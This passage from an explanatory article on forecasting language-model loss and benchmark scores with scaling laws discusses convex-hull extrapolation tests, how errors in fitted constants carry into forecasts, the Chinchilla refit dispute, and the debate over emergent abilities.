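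Using logarithms still means assuming that the step from 1 billion tokens to 10 billion is equal to the step from 10 billion to 100 billion. That is reasonable if loss follows something like a power law, but the forecaster is partly trying to check whether it will continue to do so. Zhao and Ren's result also assumes the power law. If performance depended on some fixed quantity, such as the point where a developer runs out of new text, equal multiples would no longer be equal steps.

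King and Zeng also note that including squared terms and products of variables makes the test more informative if those terms belong in the relation, but can make an interpolation look like an extrapolation if they don't. Without a strong reason to prefer one scale, the simplest precaution is to run the test on both. A system with 50 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens would be inside the hull on either scale.

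### Forecasts beyond the largest run

Every point in the hull is a weighted average of observed points, and a weighted average can't be larger than the largest number in it. Any AI system with more compute than all the observed ones is therefore outside the hull, and so is any system with a future release date. This means we can tell without running the hull test that most of the forecasts people care about would fail it. The test also doesn't distinguish a system with 1.1 times the largest observed compute from one with 10,000 times.

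For these forecasts, it is useful to measure how far outside the data they lie. The simplest measure is the *extrapolation ratio*, the compute of the system being forecast divided by the largest compute used in the fit. The Gower distance also takes into account the spread of the data. When Hoffmann and colleagues chose the size of Chinchilla, their extrapolation ratio was about 190 and their runs covered a 500-fold range of compute. On a log scale, the Gower distance was 0.85, meaning that Chinchilla was beyond the largest run by 85% of the range they had observed. On a raw scale the distance would be 191, which is not a useful figure.

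A forecast can be accurate even when the ratio is large. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to AI systems trained on data about jets, the sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce. Training each system took at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP. The researchers then trained five more systems with up to 113 times that compute, and the law predicted each one's loss to within 1%.

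The position of the runs matters as well as the size of the largest one. In *Skaling*, the Meta paper that introduced the formula of that name, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to two sets of runs. One was a full grid of system sizes and amounts of training text. The other kept only the grid's two low-compute edges, with small systems trained on many different amounts of text and systems of many sizes trained on little text. On log axes these edges form an L, and the hull of an L is a triangle that leaves out the corner with large systems and a lot of text.

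They then predicted the loss of three bigger runs, beyond the grid in both size and text. These were their average errors as a percentage of the measured loss:

| Formula | Fitted to the full grid | Fitted to the L-shaped edges |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla law | 5.17% | 14.63% |
| Skaling | 0.70% | 1.15% |

All three runs were outside the hull in both cases, so the yes-or-no test gives the same result for the whole table. Removing the observations nearest to them almost tripled the Chinchilla law's error. Some of this increase could come from having less data, because the L-shaped set used only about a fifth of the compute. Skaling's error remained small with either set, so the effect of the missing corner depended on the formula.

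Errors also appeared inside the hull. Videau and colleagues found that the Chinchilla law was wrong by several percent near some corners of a grid it had been fitted to, where model size and the amount of training text were most out of proportion.

Engineers face a similar problem when they search for the best design with a fitted formula, because the search can lead them far from the data. Zhu and Burer (2025) review several ways to limit the search in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*. The loosest simple rule keeps each variable within its observed range, which would allow the planned system (5, 90). A stricter rule keeps the design inside the hull, and a compromise by Maragno and colleagues enlarges the hull by a chosen margin. An AI forecaster could do the same, using held-out tests to set the margin. Ajroldi and colleagues' laws extrapolated successfully over about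 a factor of ten, so a margin of a tenfold increase in compute would be a reasonable start for forecasts about similar systems.

### Too many variables, or too few

The best-known objection to the hull test comes from machine learning. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that with more than about 100 variables, a new data point is almost never inside the hull of the existing ones. They cite a theorem that if points are drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions and d is large, a new point is almost certainly outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d existing points. For 100 dimensions, this threshold is about 11 trillion points.

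Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They used a neural network trained to recognise objects, which represents each image as 512 numbers. When they used 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of new images from ImageNet were inside the hull of a million training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and to 1% with 30. Yet such networks recognise new images very well, so the researchers conclude that whether an image is inside the hull is a poor guide to whether the prediction will be accurate.

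This is a strong argument against using the hull to judge an AI system that works with images or text, but a much weaker one against using it to judge a forecast about an AI system, because a scaling law has only two or three inputs and is often fitted to hundreds of runs.

The objection does apply to forecasters who describe each system with dozens of details, such as its number of layers, learning rate and training data proportions. King and Zeng themselves calculate that with ten variables, each divided into ten groups, filling every combination would take 10 billion observations. Barbiero and colleagues add that the hull test becomes useless once there are more variables than observations, because the hull is then flat and almost every new point falls outside it. With OpenAI's published set of 13 pretraining losses, this would happen at 14 variables.

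A forecaster therefore has to choose a few variables. For the loss of a larger system, a sensible set is the logarithms of parameters, total training tokens and unique training tokens. The last two differ when a developer trains on the same text more than once. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) also uses these three quantities, and only one of the five published sets of language-model runs it examines includes repeated text. For a benchmark forecast, the main variable would be loss or log compute, with a yes-or-no variable for any important difference in training method. For a trend over time, the only variable is the release date.

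Parameters and tokens determine compute, so it doesn't need to be included as well. On log axes, adding it makes no difference to the hull test. This is consistent with Balestriero and colleagues' experiments, in which the result depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. A redundant variable doesn't increase that dimension. Adding compute does change the Gower distance, however, because that measure counts every variable equally. In the invented example, adding log compute reduces the distance from (5, 90) to (100, 10) from 0.80 to 0.57.

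Leaving out an important variable is worse, because it can make an extrapolation look like an interpolation. The planned system with 25 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens was inside the hull on log axes. Suppose the three observed runs never repeated text, but the developer of the new system has only 4 billion unique tokens and will go through them ten times. The smallest number of unique tokens in the observed runs is 10 billion, so including this variable puts the system outside the hull. A forecaster who left it out would still find the system inside.

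A new system is outside the hull if it differs on a variable that had the same value in every observed run, however similar it is otherwise. For example, all the observed systems may have had only pretraining, while the new one will also have reinforcement learning. The Gower distance can't be calculated in this case, because the variable's observed range is zero. Another distance measure wouldn't help, because the forecaster has no data on the effect of adding reinforcement learning.

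Analysts can also overlook a variable because nobody recorded it or thought it important. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law that implied a different split of compute between parameters and text than Hoffmann and colleagues' later law did. According to Videau and colleagues, other researchers traced the disagreement to details such as which parameters each team counted, how it calculated compute for the network's last layer, and how it tuned the training process. A hull test on parameters and tokens could not have detected any of these differences. King and Zeng state that their tests assume the analyst has chosen the right variables and measured them correctly.

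### Does failing the test mean the forecast is biased?

Sambanis and Michaelides tested King and Zeng's methods on artificial data with known answers. They assigned cases to a treated and an untreated group at random, so the comparison was unbiased. The hull test still classified many of the comparisons as extrapolations, and it classified more of them that way when there were fewer observations or more variables. Discarding those cases made the estimates less precise without reducing bias. They proposed counting a prediction as an extrapolation only if the population the data came from could not contain such a case.

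In their reply, King and Zeng reran the simulation and measured the average distance from each case to the most similar case in the other group. This distance increased as the number of variables rose from 2 to 11 and as the number of observations fell from 500 to 100. The data had become sparser, so the hull test had responded to a real change.

They also objected to using the population to judge whether a prediction is an extrapolation. Suppose that a variable has been observed only at 0, 1 and 3, and an analyst wants a prediction at 200. If the analyst assumes that the variable follows a Poisson distribution, which allows every whole number from zero up, then 200 is a possible value and the prediction doesn't count as an extrapolation. If the analyst assumes a normal distribution, which allows every number, no prediction would ever count as one. Finally, they pointed out that Sambanis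 and Michaelides had assumed the correct statistical model in their simulations, which left no model dependence to test for.

The simulations are good evidence that a prediction can fail the hull test without being biased, and the particle-physics forecasts are a real example of this. King and Zeng don't refute this in their reply, and they don't need to, because their tests measure how much a prediction could depend on its formula. For AI forecasts, though, the alternative that Sambanis and Michaelides propose would be hard to defend. Developers deliberately make future AI systems larger or train them differently, so those systems are not random draws from the same population as existing ones.

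Conn and colleagues' simulations are closer to this situation. They generated 100 artificial landscapes, each with 900 squares containing different numbers of animals, and estimated the total from counts in 45 squares. In one version, most counts were near a base in the middle, as they might be if researchers wanted to save on travel. Two of the three types of statistical model overestimated the total by about 30% on average. When the estimates included only squares that passed Conn and colleagues' test, the average error fell to nearly zero. AI developers also have many observations at small scale, where they are cheap, and few at large scale, where they are expensive. But a forecaster who keeps only the predictions that pass will have none for the largest systems, just as the restricted estimates left out part of the landscape.

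## Predicting the loss of larger systems

Almost every loss forecast that a developer needs is outside the convex hull of the training runs, so developers need to estimate how large the forecast's error could be. Some of the error comes from the choice of formula. The rest comes from the fitted constants and can be large even when the formula is exactly right.

### How errors in the constants reach the forecast

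Suppose a developer always divides compute between parameters and text in the best way. The Chinchilla scaling law then simplifies to

L(C) = E + A C^(−a)

where a = αβ/(α + β). With the constants from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, a is 0.178.

Measuring compute from the middle of the data makes the errors easier to follow. Let r be the compute of the future system divided by the compute at the middle of the fitted range (on a log scale), and let m be the loss above the floor at that middle point. The curve becomes

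L = E + m r^(−a)

Small errors δE, δm and δa in the three constants change the forecast by about

δL ≈ δE + r^(−a) δm − m r^(−a) ln(r) δa

We get the variance by squaring the right-hand side, then replacing each squared error with its variance and each product of two errors with their covariance.

The effect of an error in the exponent grows at first as the forecast moves further from the data. An error of 0.01 changes the loss above the floor by about 2.3% for every tenfold increase in compute, which is the logarithmic growth that Zhao and Ren describe. But the loss above the floor shrinks as compute increases, so the effect on the total loss peaks when ln(r) = 1/a, where r is compute relative to the middle run and a is the exponent. For an exponent of 0.178, the peak is at about 270 times the middle run's compute. An error in the floor does not shrink, so it causes most of the error in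 distant forecasts.

The three errors are also strongly correlated. The runs usually determine the loss and its slope at the middle of the data quite accurately. If a fit has a higher floor, it must therefore have less loss above the floor and a larger exponent:

δm = −δE

δa = a δE / m

Substituting these into the formula for δL leaves only the floor error:

δL ≈ [1 − r^(−a) (1 + a ln r)] δE

The bracketed term is the share of the floor error that carries over into the forecast. It is zero at the middle of the data, grows roughly with the square of the logarithmic distance from there, and approaches 1 far away. The table uses the refitted exponent and assumes that the runs cover 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so the largest run has 22 times the compute of the middle one. The floor error of 0.03 is the standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated.

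| Extrapolation ratio | Share of the floor error in the forecast | Effect of a floor error of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.003 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.008 |
| 100 | 40% | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 64% | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000 | 80% | 0.024 |

Within the fitted range, the same floor error moves the curve by at most 0.007, about as much as changing the random seed can, so fits with different floors can look equally good.

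Ignoring the correlations among the three errors would make the forecast's standard error 0.033 instead of 0.012 at a ratio of 100, and eleven times too large at a ratio of 1. Readers therefore can't work out a forecast's error from the published standard errors of the constants without their covariances. The coefficients can also look much less reliable than they are. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, but most of that uncertainty is tied to the exponent β and cancels near the data.

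If the floor were known, the fit would be a straight line on log scales. Lourie and colleagues use this simpler case to calculate how much each measurement influences the forecast. With K sizes, an error in the log loss at size j moves the forecast by that error times

h = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u − ū)/S

where u is the logarithm of size j, u* is the logarithm of the target size, ū is the average over the fitted sizes, and S is the sum of their squared distances from ū. They fitted systems of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. For a target of 268 million, the four weights are −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6.

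Because of the negative weights, poor tuning of the smallest systems makes the forecast for a larger system too optimistic. Poor tuning can only raise a system's loss, and it is most likely in the smallest systems. At 134 million parameters, 28.1% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 7.9% at 4 million. If poor tuning makes the loss at 4 million parameters 1% too high, the forecast for 268 million comes out 1.1% too low.

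### Why some forecasts hold and others spread apart

Lourie and colleagues' results include both good and bad extrapolations. Their scaling law, fitted to nearly 3,500 runs at the four small sizes, predicted the loss at 268 million parameters with a typical error of 0.0045 bits per character, or about 0.012 in the units used here. That system had eight times the parameters and about 64 times the compute of the largest system used in the fit.

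By contrast, the independent fits that agreed near the data but had very different floors each used only 128 runs, at the same four sizes. The researchers concluded that when designs are compared by extrapolating far enough, the choice depends on estimates of their floors, and that these estimates are unreliable until the loss has begun to level off.

The particle-physics forecasts in *Predict before you train*, all within 1% of the measured loss, seem more encouraging. The researchers had fitted the Chinchilla formula to 136 measurements, each the best of several runs, at 3 × 10^15 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP. These are the results for the five larger systems:

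| Parameters | Extrapolation ratio | Measured loss | Predicted loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5 | 0.7859 | 0.7807 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10 | 0.7706 | 0.7732 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19 | 0.7675 | 0.7678 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 37 | 0.7634 | 0.7633 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113 | 0.7583 | 0.7567 | −0.22% |

The average error was 0.26%. This is a good result, but the losses were so similar that a guess of 0.772 for every system would have been within 2%.

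The extrapolation was also shorter than a ratio of 113 suggests. Each of the five systems processed about 3 billion jets, compared with at most 1 billion in the fitted runs. Most of the extra compute went into larger systems. In the fitted formula, the data penalty contributes 0.73 to the largest system's predicted loss of 0.757, and the size penalty only 0.02. The forecast therefore extrapolated far in size, which had little effect on the loss, but only about threefold in the number of jets, which had a large effect.

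The study's floor was no better determined than those in Lourie and colleagues' comparison. The best fit put it at almost zero, which can't be right, because even a perfect classifier would be unsure about some jets. Floors of up to about 0.2 fitted almost as well. This uncertainty barely affected the five forecasts because the data exponent was only 0.059 and the increase in data was small. If the loss and slope are held fixed at 60 million jets, a typical amount for the fitted runs, raising the floor from 0 to 0.2 changes the data part of the forecast at 3 billion jets by about 0.006. At 3 trillion jets, the same change in the floor would raise the data part by 0.03, from 0.49 to 0.52.

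The two studies don't conflict. Lourie and colleagues' law also worked at a moderate distance, and the disagreement appeared when they extrapolated further. The runs behind their independent fits also covered a narrower range of compute, roughly 200-fold compared with 1,000-fold for the particle-physics runs. In addition, language models have larger exponents. The refitted Chinchilla law has a data exponent of 0.366, six times that of the jets, so uncertainty about the floor affects its forecasts much sooner.

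The five particle-physics systems also differed from the fitted ones in processing 16,384 jets per training step instead of 512 and in going through the data about 2.8 times. The forecast held despite these changes, which is some evidence that the relation persists. But the researchers measured loss on the training data, and a system can do better on jets it has already seen than on new ones.

There is now a strong result for language models as well. Marin, an open project that trains language models, registered a forecast before training the largest of its Delphi systems, which has 25 billion parameters and used 10^23 FLOP. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of the smaller systems, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and needed 1/300 of the compute used for the run itself. For a loss of about 2, an error of 0.2% is 0.004, which is no larger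 than the ordinary variation between runs with different random seeds.

But the same runs allow very different forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting procedure to 81 Delphi runs and three other sets of language-model runs, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well as the ones the procedure returned. At 300 times the largest compute in the fitted runs, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset, in their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss.

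These factors are so large partly because loss falls slowly. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, 14 times the compute at that distance lowers the loss by about 0.05, though that is still more than ten times the 0.004 error in the Delphi example. Marin's success is good evidence for the curve it chose, but the small runs had not ruled out the other curves.

Even the full range of predictions from good fits can miss the true loss. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten observations from two joined power laws, added 2% noise, and fitted a floor plus a single power law. At 300 times the largest compute, every fit within 1% of the best one predicts a loss between 0.12 and 0.24, but the curve that generated the data gives 0.045. That curve has no floor, but the fitted formula represents the bend between the two power laws as the start of one.

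### The disagreement over size and data

Developers also use scaling laws to decide how to divide compute between more parameters and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that parameters should grow much faster than text. GPT-3, from the same year, was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that the two should grow at the same rate, and they trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. Lourie and colleagues write that the earlier advice had left language models under-trained.

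Tomer Porian and colleagues, and Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, later traced the disagreement to details that distort small runs more than large ones, according to a summary by Lourie and colleagues. One is whether researchers count the embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers. Another is the length of the warm-up, the opening stage of training in which the system's adjustments gradually get bigger. A warm-up of fixed length takes up a larger share of a short run. The third is whether researchers tuned the training settings separately at each scale.

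Including the embedding table would add 93% to the parameter count of Lourie and colleagues' smallest system but only 19% to that of their largest. Whether the count includes the table therefore changes how quickly loss seems to fall with size.

However, six ways of counting parameters each gave a reasonable scaling law, and tuning mattered far more than the choice among them. Both findings can be true, because the loss changes little near the best split of compute between model size and training data. Gopher and Chinchilla had similar compute budgets but very different splits, and their predicted losses differ by only 0.03. A small error in the measured losses can therefore shift the estimated best split a long way while hardly affecting the loss forecast.

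In DeepMind's paper, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways and got conflicting results. They trained systems of fixed sizes on different amounts of text, trained systems of different sizes with fixed compute budgets, and fitted the five-constant formula for L(N, D). At Chinchilla's scale, the first two methods supported about 20 tokens per parameter, while the fitted formula implied about 70.

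Hoffmann and colleagues also reported a suspiciously narrow confidence interval for how the best number of parameters grows with compute. In the formula, it grows as compute to the power β/(α + β), and they gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for this power. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated 0.513, with an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times as wide as the original. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so narrowing the interval 50 times would take 2,500 times as many runs as the 240 in the refit, or 600,000, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues probably used fewer than 500.

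One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors later explained what had happened. Fitting software adjusts the constants step by step until further changes hardly improve the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the software stopped too early. It also stopped early in every bootstrap refit, so the constants stayed close to their starting values and the interval was far too narrow.

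*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) supports this account. The paper recovered the runs again from the published figure and got an interval about 0.045 wide. It could reproduce the narrow interval by starting each refit from the finished fit instead of fitting it independently. Its central estimate was about 0.50, so the advice to increase size and text at the same rate still holds.

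The original fit and the refit use the same formula and largely the same runs, which makes them a useful real example of how errors grow:

| System | Loss from the original fit | Loss from the refit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.53 | 2.53 | less than 0.001 |
| Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 | 0.05 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's parameters and tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 | 0.08 |
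| A thousand times as many of each | 1.72 | 1.83 | 0.11 |

The first system is near the middle of the fitted range, where the two fits give nearly identical predictions. For larger systems, the gap between the predictions approaches the difference between the two floors, 1.69 and 1.82. The original constants fit the 240 runs measurably worse overall, but comparing the two fits at a typical run would not reveal this.

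### How fitting choices move the result

A 2025 survey by Margaret Li, Sneha Kudugunta and Luke Zettlemoyer examined how researchers fit scaling laws. According to Mlodozeniec and Frei's summary, it found that researchers use many different formulas, error measures and starting values, and often don't report these choices. Lourie and colleagues write that the survey also found that many scaling laws were hard to reproduce and that those based on systems of 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable.

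Fitting a curve requires choosing which measure of error to minimise. Ordinary least squares gives a lot of weight to a few bad runs. Hoffmann and colleagues used the *Huber loss*, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, and applied it to the logarithm of the loss. In the particle-physics study, switching between such measures was one of the changes that moved the floor between 0 and 0.2 while barely affecting the quality of fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei make the informal observation that measuring error in log loss gave them better extrapolations than measuring it in raw loss.

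Starting values matter because the fitting problem has many local solutions, where any small change makes the fit worse although a better fit exists elsewhere. Researchers usually deal with this by running the fit from each point in a grid of starting values and keeping the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei tested this approach with a slower method that can't miss the best fit. It divides the possible constants into boxes, calculates the smallest error that any constants in each box could achieve, and discards every box that can't beat the best fit found so far. It then splits the remaining boxes and repeats.

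A standard-sized grid of 3,125 starting points gave fitting errors between 2% and 180% above the minimum on the four real datasets. On Meta's Llama 3 runs, a grid of only 32 starting points did better. Some of the 14-fold to 146-fold disagreement therefore came from incomplete fitting, and a better search would narrow it. But in the artificial example, two nearly optimal fits still differed 75-fold.

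Researchers also have to decide which runs to leave out. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five with very little text for their size, some of which had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute. This was reasonable for forecasting systems with much more text per parameter, but their fit provides little evidence about systems as short of text as those five. Lourie and colleagues left out the two shortest training lengths at each size, which noticeably improved their predictions for larger systems. Using results from after the final stage of training, in which the adjustments shrink towards zero, helped much more, cutting the squared error on the largest system by 98%.

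*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the most popular way of finding the best split of compute between model size and training data. For each fixed compute budget, the researcher plots loss against the logarithm of model size, fits a parabola and takes its lowest point. The true curve is lopsided unless the exponents for size and data are equal, so the parabola's lowest point is slightly off even with perfect measurements. The error increases when the sampled sizes cover a wider range or are not centred on the best one.

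At the compute of Meta's largest Llama 3 system, the parabolas fitted to the published Llama 3 runs gave an optimal amount of training text about 60% higher than a direct fit of the whole formula did. Using the parabolas' estimate would waste 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million. Most of the difference between the two estimates disappeared when Czech and colleagues removed sets of runs that were badly centred or had hardly any curvature.

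Even rounding a parameter can noticeably change the predicted loss. DeepMind's paper printed β as 0.28, although the more precise value in its source files was 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded exponent makes the data penalty 13% too large, which adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss, more than the standard error of the floor.

### Warning signs

A trend in the residuals, the gaps between measured and predicted losses, is the easiest warning sign to check. When plotted against compute, size and tokens per parameter, the residuals should scatter evenly around zero. A drift among the largest runs is the most worrying, because those runs are closest to the forecast and influence it most. In the particle-physics table, the last four errors move steadily from +0.34% to −0.22%, and the loss fell only three quarters as much as predicted across those systems. If that continued, forecasts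 for still larger systems would be too optimistic. But the first system doesn't fit the pattern, and five runs are too few to establish a trend.

Another sign is an exponent that keeps changing as the forecaster drops the smallest runs and refits. This happens when the losses approach a floor that the formula leaves out. If losses followed the refitted Chinchilla law exactly, a pure power law fitted near 6 × 10^18 FLOP would have an exponent of about 0.07, and one fitted near 3 × 10^21 FLOP would have an exponent of about 0.03. A formula with the right shape should give roughly the same exponent each time, although it will vary more as fewer runs remain. Because the fitted floor and exponent tend to move together, it also helps to check how much the forecast itself changes.

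If the fitted floor is far below every observed loss, the runs have hardly begun to level off, so the estimate of where they will level off comes mostly from the formula rather than the data. The particle-physics fit is an extreme case, with a floor of practically zero and a lowest measured loss of 0.758. Its forecasts were still accurate, so a low floor doesn't necessarily make a forecast wrong. To check how much the choice of floor affects a prediction, a forecaster can fix the floor at several values that fit about equally well, refit the other constants, and compare the predictions for the system in question.

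## From loss to performance on tasks

Marin forecast the loss of its largest Delphi system to within 0.2%, but the system's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, was much harder to predict. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the scores of smaller Delphi systems. The curve's forecast was 12 percentage points below the true score of 25.9%, even though the extrapolation ratio was only 10.

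A loss curve gets flatter as systems grow, which limits the effect of errors. But task scores are modeled with an S-curve, and forecasters often have to predict its steep part using data only from the first flat part, where scores are near chance.

### What scores near chance leave open

Take an invented exam with four choices per question, so that guessing earns 25%. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of compute, and suppose that

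score = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(−2(x − x₀)))

where x₀ is the midpoint of the rise. A laboratory has tested systems trained with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. These are the scores for three possible midpoints:

| Compute (FLOP) | Midpoint at 10^24 | Midpoint at 10^25 | Midpoint at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 10^21 | 25.2% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 10^22 | 26.3% | 25.2% | 25.0% |
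| 10^24 | 62.5% | 33.9% | 26.3% |
| 10^25 | 91.1% | 62.5% | 33.9% |

If the exam has 1,000 questions, a score near 25% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so the three tested systems can't show which curve is right. The laboratory would need more than 4,000 questions to separate the first curve from the third by two standard errors, and about 290,000 to separate the second from the third.

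This example is generous, because it fixes the steepness and the ceiling in advance. Far below the midpoint, an S-curve of height H and steepness k is almost exactly an exponential:

score − 0.25 ≈ H e^(k(x − x₀))

Halving H lowers the level at which scores plateau from 100% to 62.5%. If the midpoint also moves to 2.2 times less compute, the early scores stay almost the same, so we can't tell from them which plateau to expect.

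Real scores can be even less informative. *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) gives results for 435 small systems on 2,000 MMLU questions. The probabilities the systems gave to the possible answers differed on every question, but the scores took at most ten values, all within five questions of 24.2%. The letter with the highest probability hardly ever changed, so the score mostly reflected which letter the systems favoured.

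Where the curve is steep, small errors in the predicted loss cause large errors in the predicted score. At the midpoint of the first curve, the score rises by 37.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, while the loss in the refitted Chinchilla law falls by only about 0.058. An error of 0.01 in the predicted loss therefore moves the predicted score by about 6 points. At an extrapolation ratio of 100, Besiroglu and colleagues' uncertainty about the irreducible loss causes an error of about 0.012 in the predicted loss, which would move the predicted score by about 8 points.

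### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller systems lack it and larger ones have it. The paper argues that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller systems. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, the GPT-3 family scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply.

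*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes a similar jump on one benchmark. A system with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. The last score seems surprisingly high or low depending on the formula used to extrapolate from the first two. A straight line through them, plotted against the logarithm of size, reaches only 32% at 175 billion parameters, while an S-curve from 0% to 100% through the same two scores reaches 99%.

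People have also proposed wrong explanations for scores at chance. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be responsible. Chinchilla also did no better than guessing, but PaLM, a later Google system trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, scored above chance without the major changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

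In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer has n tokens, the system gets each one right with probability p, and its errors are independent. If only a completely correct answer counts, then

accuracy ≈ p^n

For a five-token answer, raising p, the probability of getting each token right, from 50% to 70% raises accuracy from 3% to 17%, and raising p to 90% brings accuracy to 59%. Steady progress on individual tokens can therefore look like a late, sudden improvement on the task.

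"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in performance come from how answers are scored. GPT-3 systems multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong tokens instead of whether the whole answer was correct, performance improved smoothly with size. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, two scoring methods accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had reported. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the correct option has the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA systems, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the system gives to the correct option.

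Small tests can also hide a system's ability. A system that gets each token right half the time will get all ten tokens of an answer right about once in 1,000 questions, so it has an 82% chance of scoring zero on a 200-question test. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, every GPT-3 system they tested scored above chance.

Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six emergent tasks improved while the scores stayed near chance. But they considered the scoring method "at best an incomplete explanation" for sudden jumps in scores, partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where no intermediate steps could earn partial credit. They added that the improving loss can't be used to predict the scale at which the score will rise. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also thought the 2023 work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

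Scores at chance may hide a measurable trend. A forecaster can look for one by testing models on more questions or by using a continuous measure, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. If no measure shows a trend, the data contain no information about when scores will rise, and any date or scale in the forecast comes from the formula.

Even with a clear trend, the forecaster needs a second formula to turn it into a task score. If p, the probability that each token is correct, reaches 90%, a five-token answer is fully correct 59% of the time when errors are independent, but 90% of the time when all the errors fall in the same 10% of answers. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence is not literally true, so a forecaster who uses p^n should at least check the formula on systems that already score well above zero.

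### Two steps or one

The two-step method, which Meta's researchers used for Llama 3, uses compute to predict a continuous measure such as loss, then uses a second curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score. The second curve can be very regular. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted average accuracy against loss for systems that differed in size and in how their training stretched a limited supply of text, and they all fell on a single curve. For benchmarks too hard for small systems, the paper plotted loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy, and the systems again fell on a single curve.

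The relationship between loss and task performance depends on both the training text and the text used to measure loss. According to a 2026 summary by Lourie and colleagues, systems with the same loss have the same ability even if their size, architecture and training settings differ, provided they were trained on the same data. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho compared systems trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups showed the same relationship between loss and performance on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 systems seemed much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, measuring loss on code instead of C4 reversed which training text seemed better.

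A simpler approach is to fit the score directly to compute. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, researchers at Apple let Q be the share of the distance from chance to a perfect score that a system has covered. They used the formula

−ln Q = A / C^α

They fitted this simple power law to systems trained with 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the scores of systems with up to 6.7 times as much compute on twelve benchmarks. They also fitted a "broken" power law, whose exponent can change at some amount of compute. The average error was 2.0 points for the simple law and 2.5 for the broken one.

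The errors varied widely around those averages, and each formula was better on six of the twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the simple law was off by 1.9 points and the broken one by 5.6. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the simple law was off by 2.6 points and the broken one by 0.4. Both formulas had their largest errors on GSM8K, at 5.6 and 8.1 points.

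In a separate comparison, the researchers included the two-step method, using either a straight line or an S-curve to convert loss into score:

| Method | Typical error on the fitted systems | Average error on larger systems |
|---|---|---|
| Simple power law | 1.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Broken power law | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Two steps, straight line | 2.3 points | 4.4 points |
| Two steps, S-curve | 1.7 points | 4.7 points |

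The broken law fitted the smaller systems best, but the simple law was more accurate on the larger ones, so choosing the formula with the closest fit would have produced a less accurate forecast. The researchers attribute the two-step method's larger errors to its second curve, which magnifies any error in the predicted loss.

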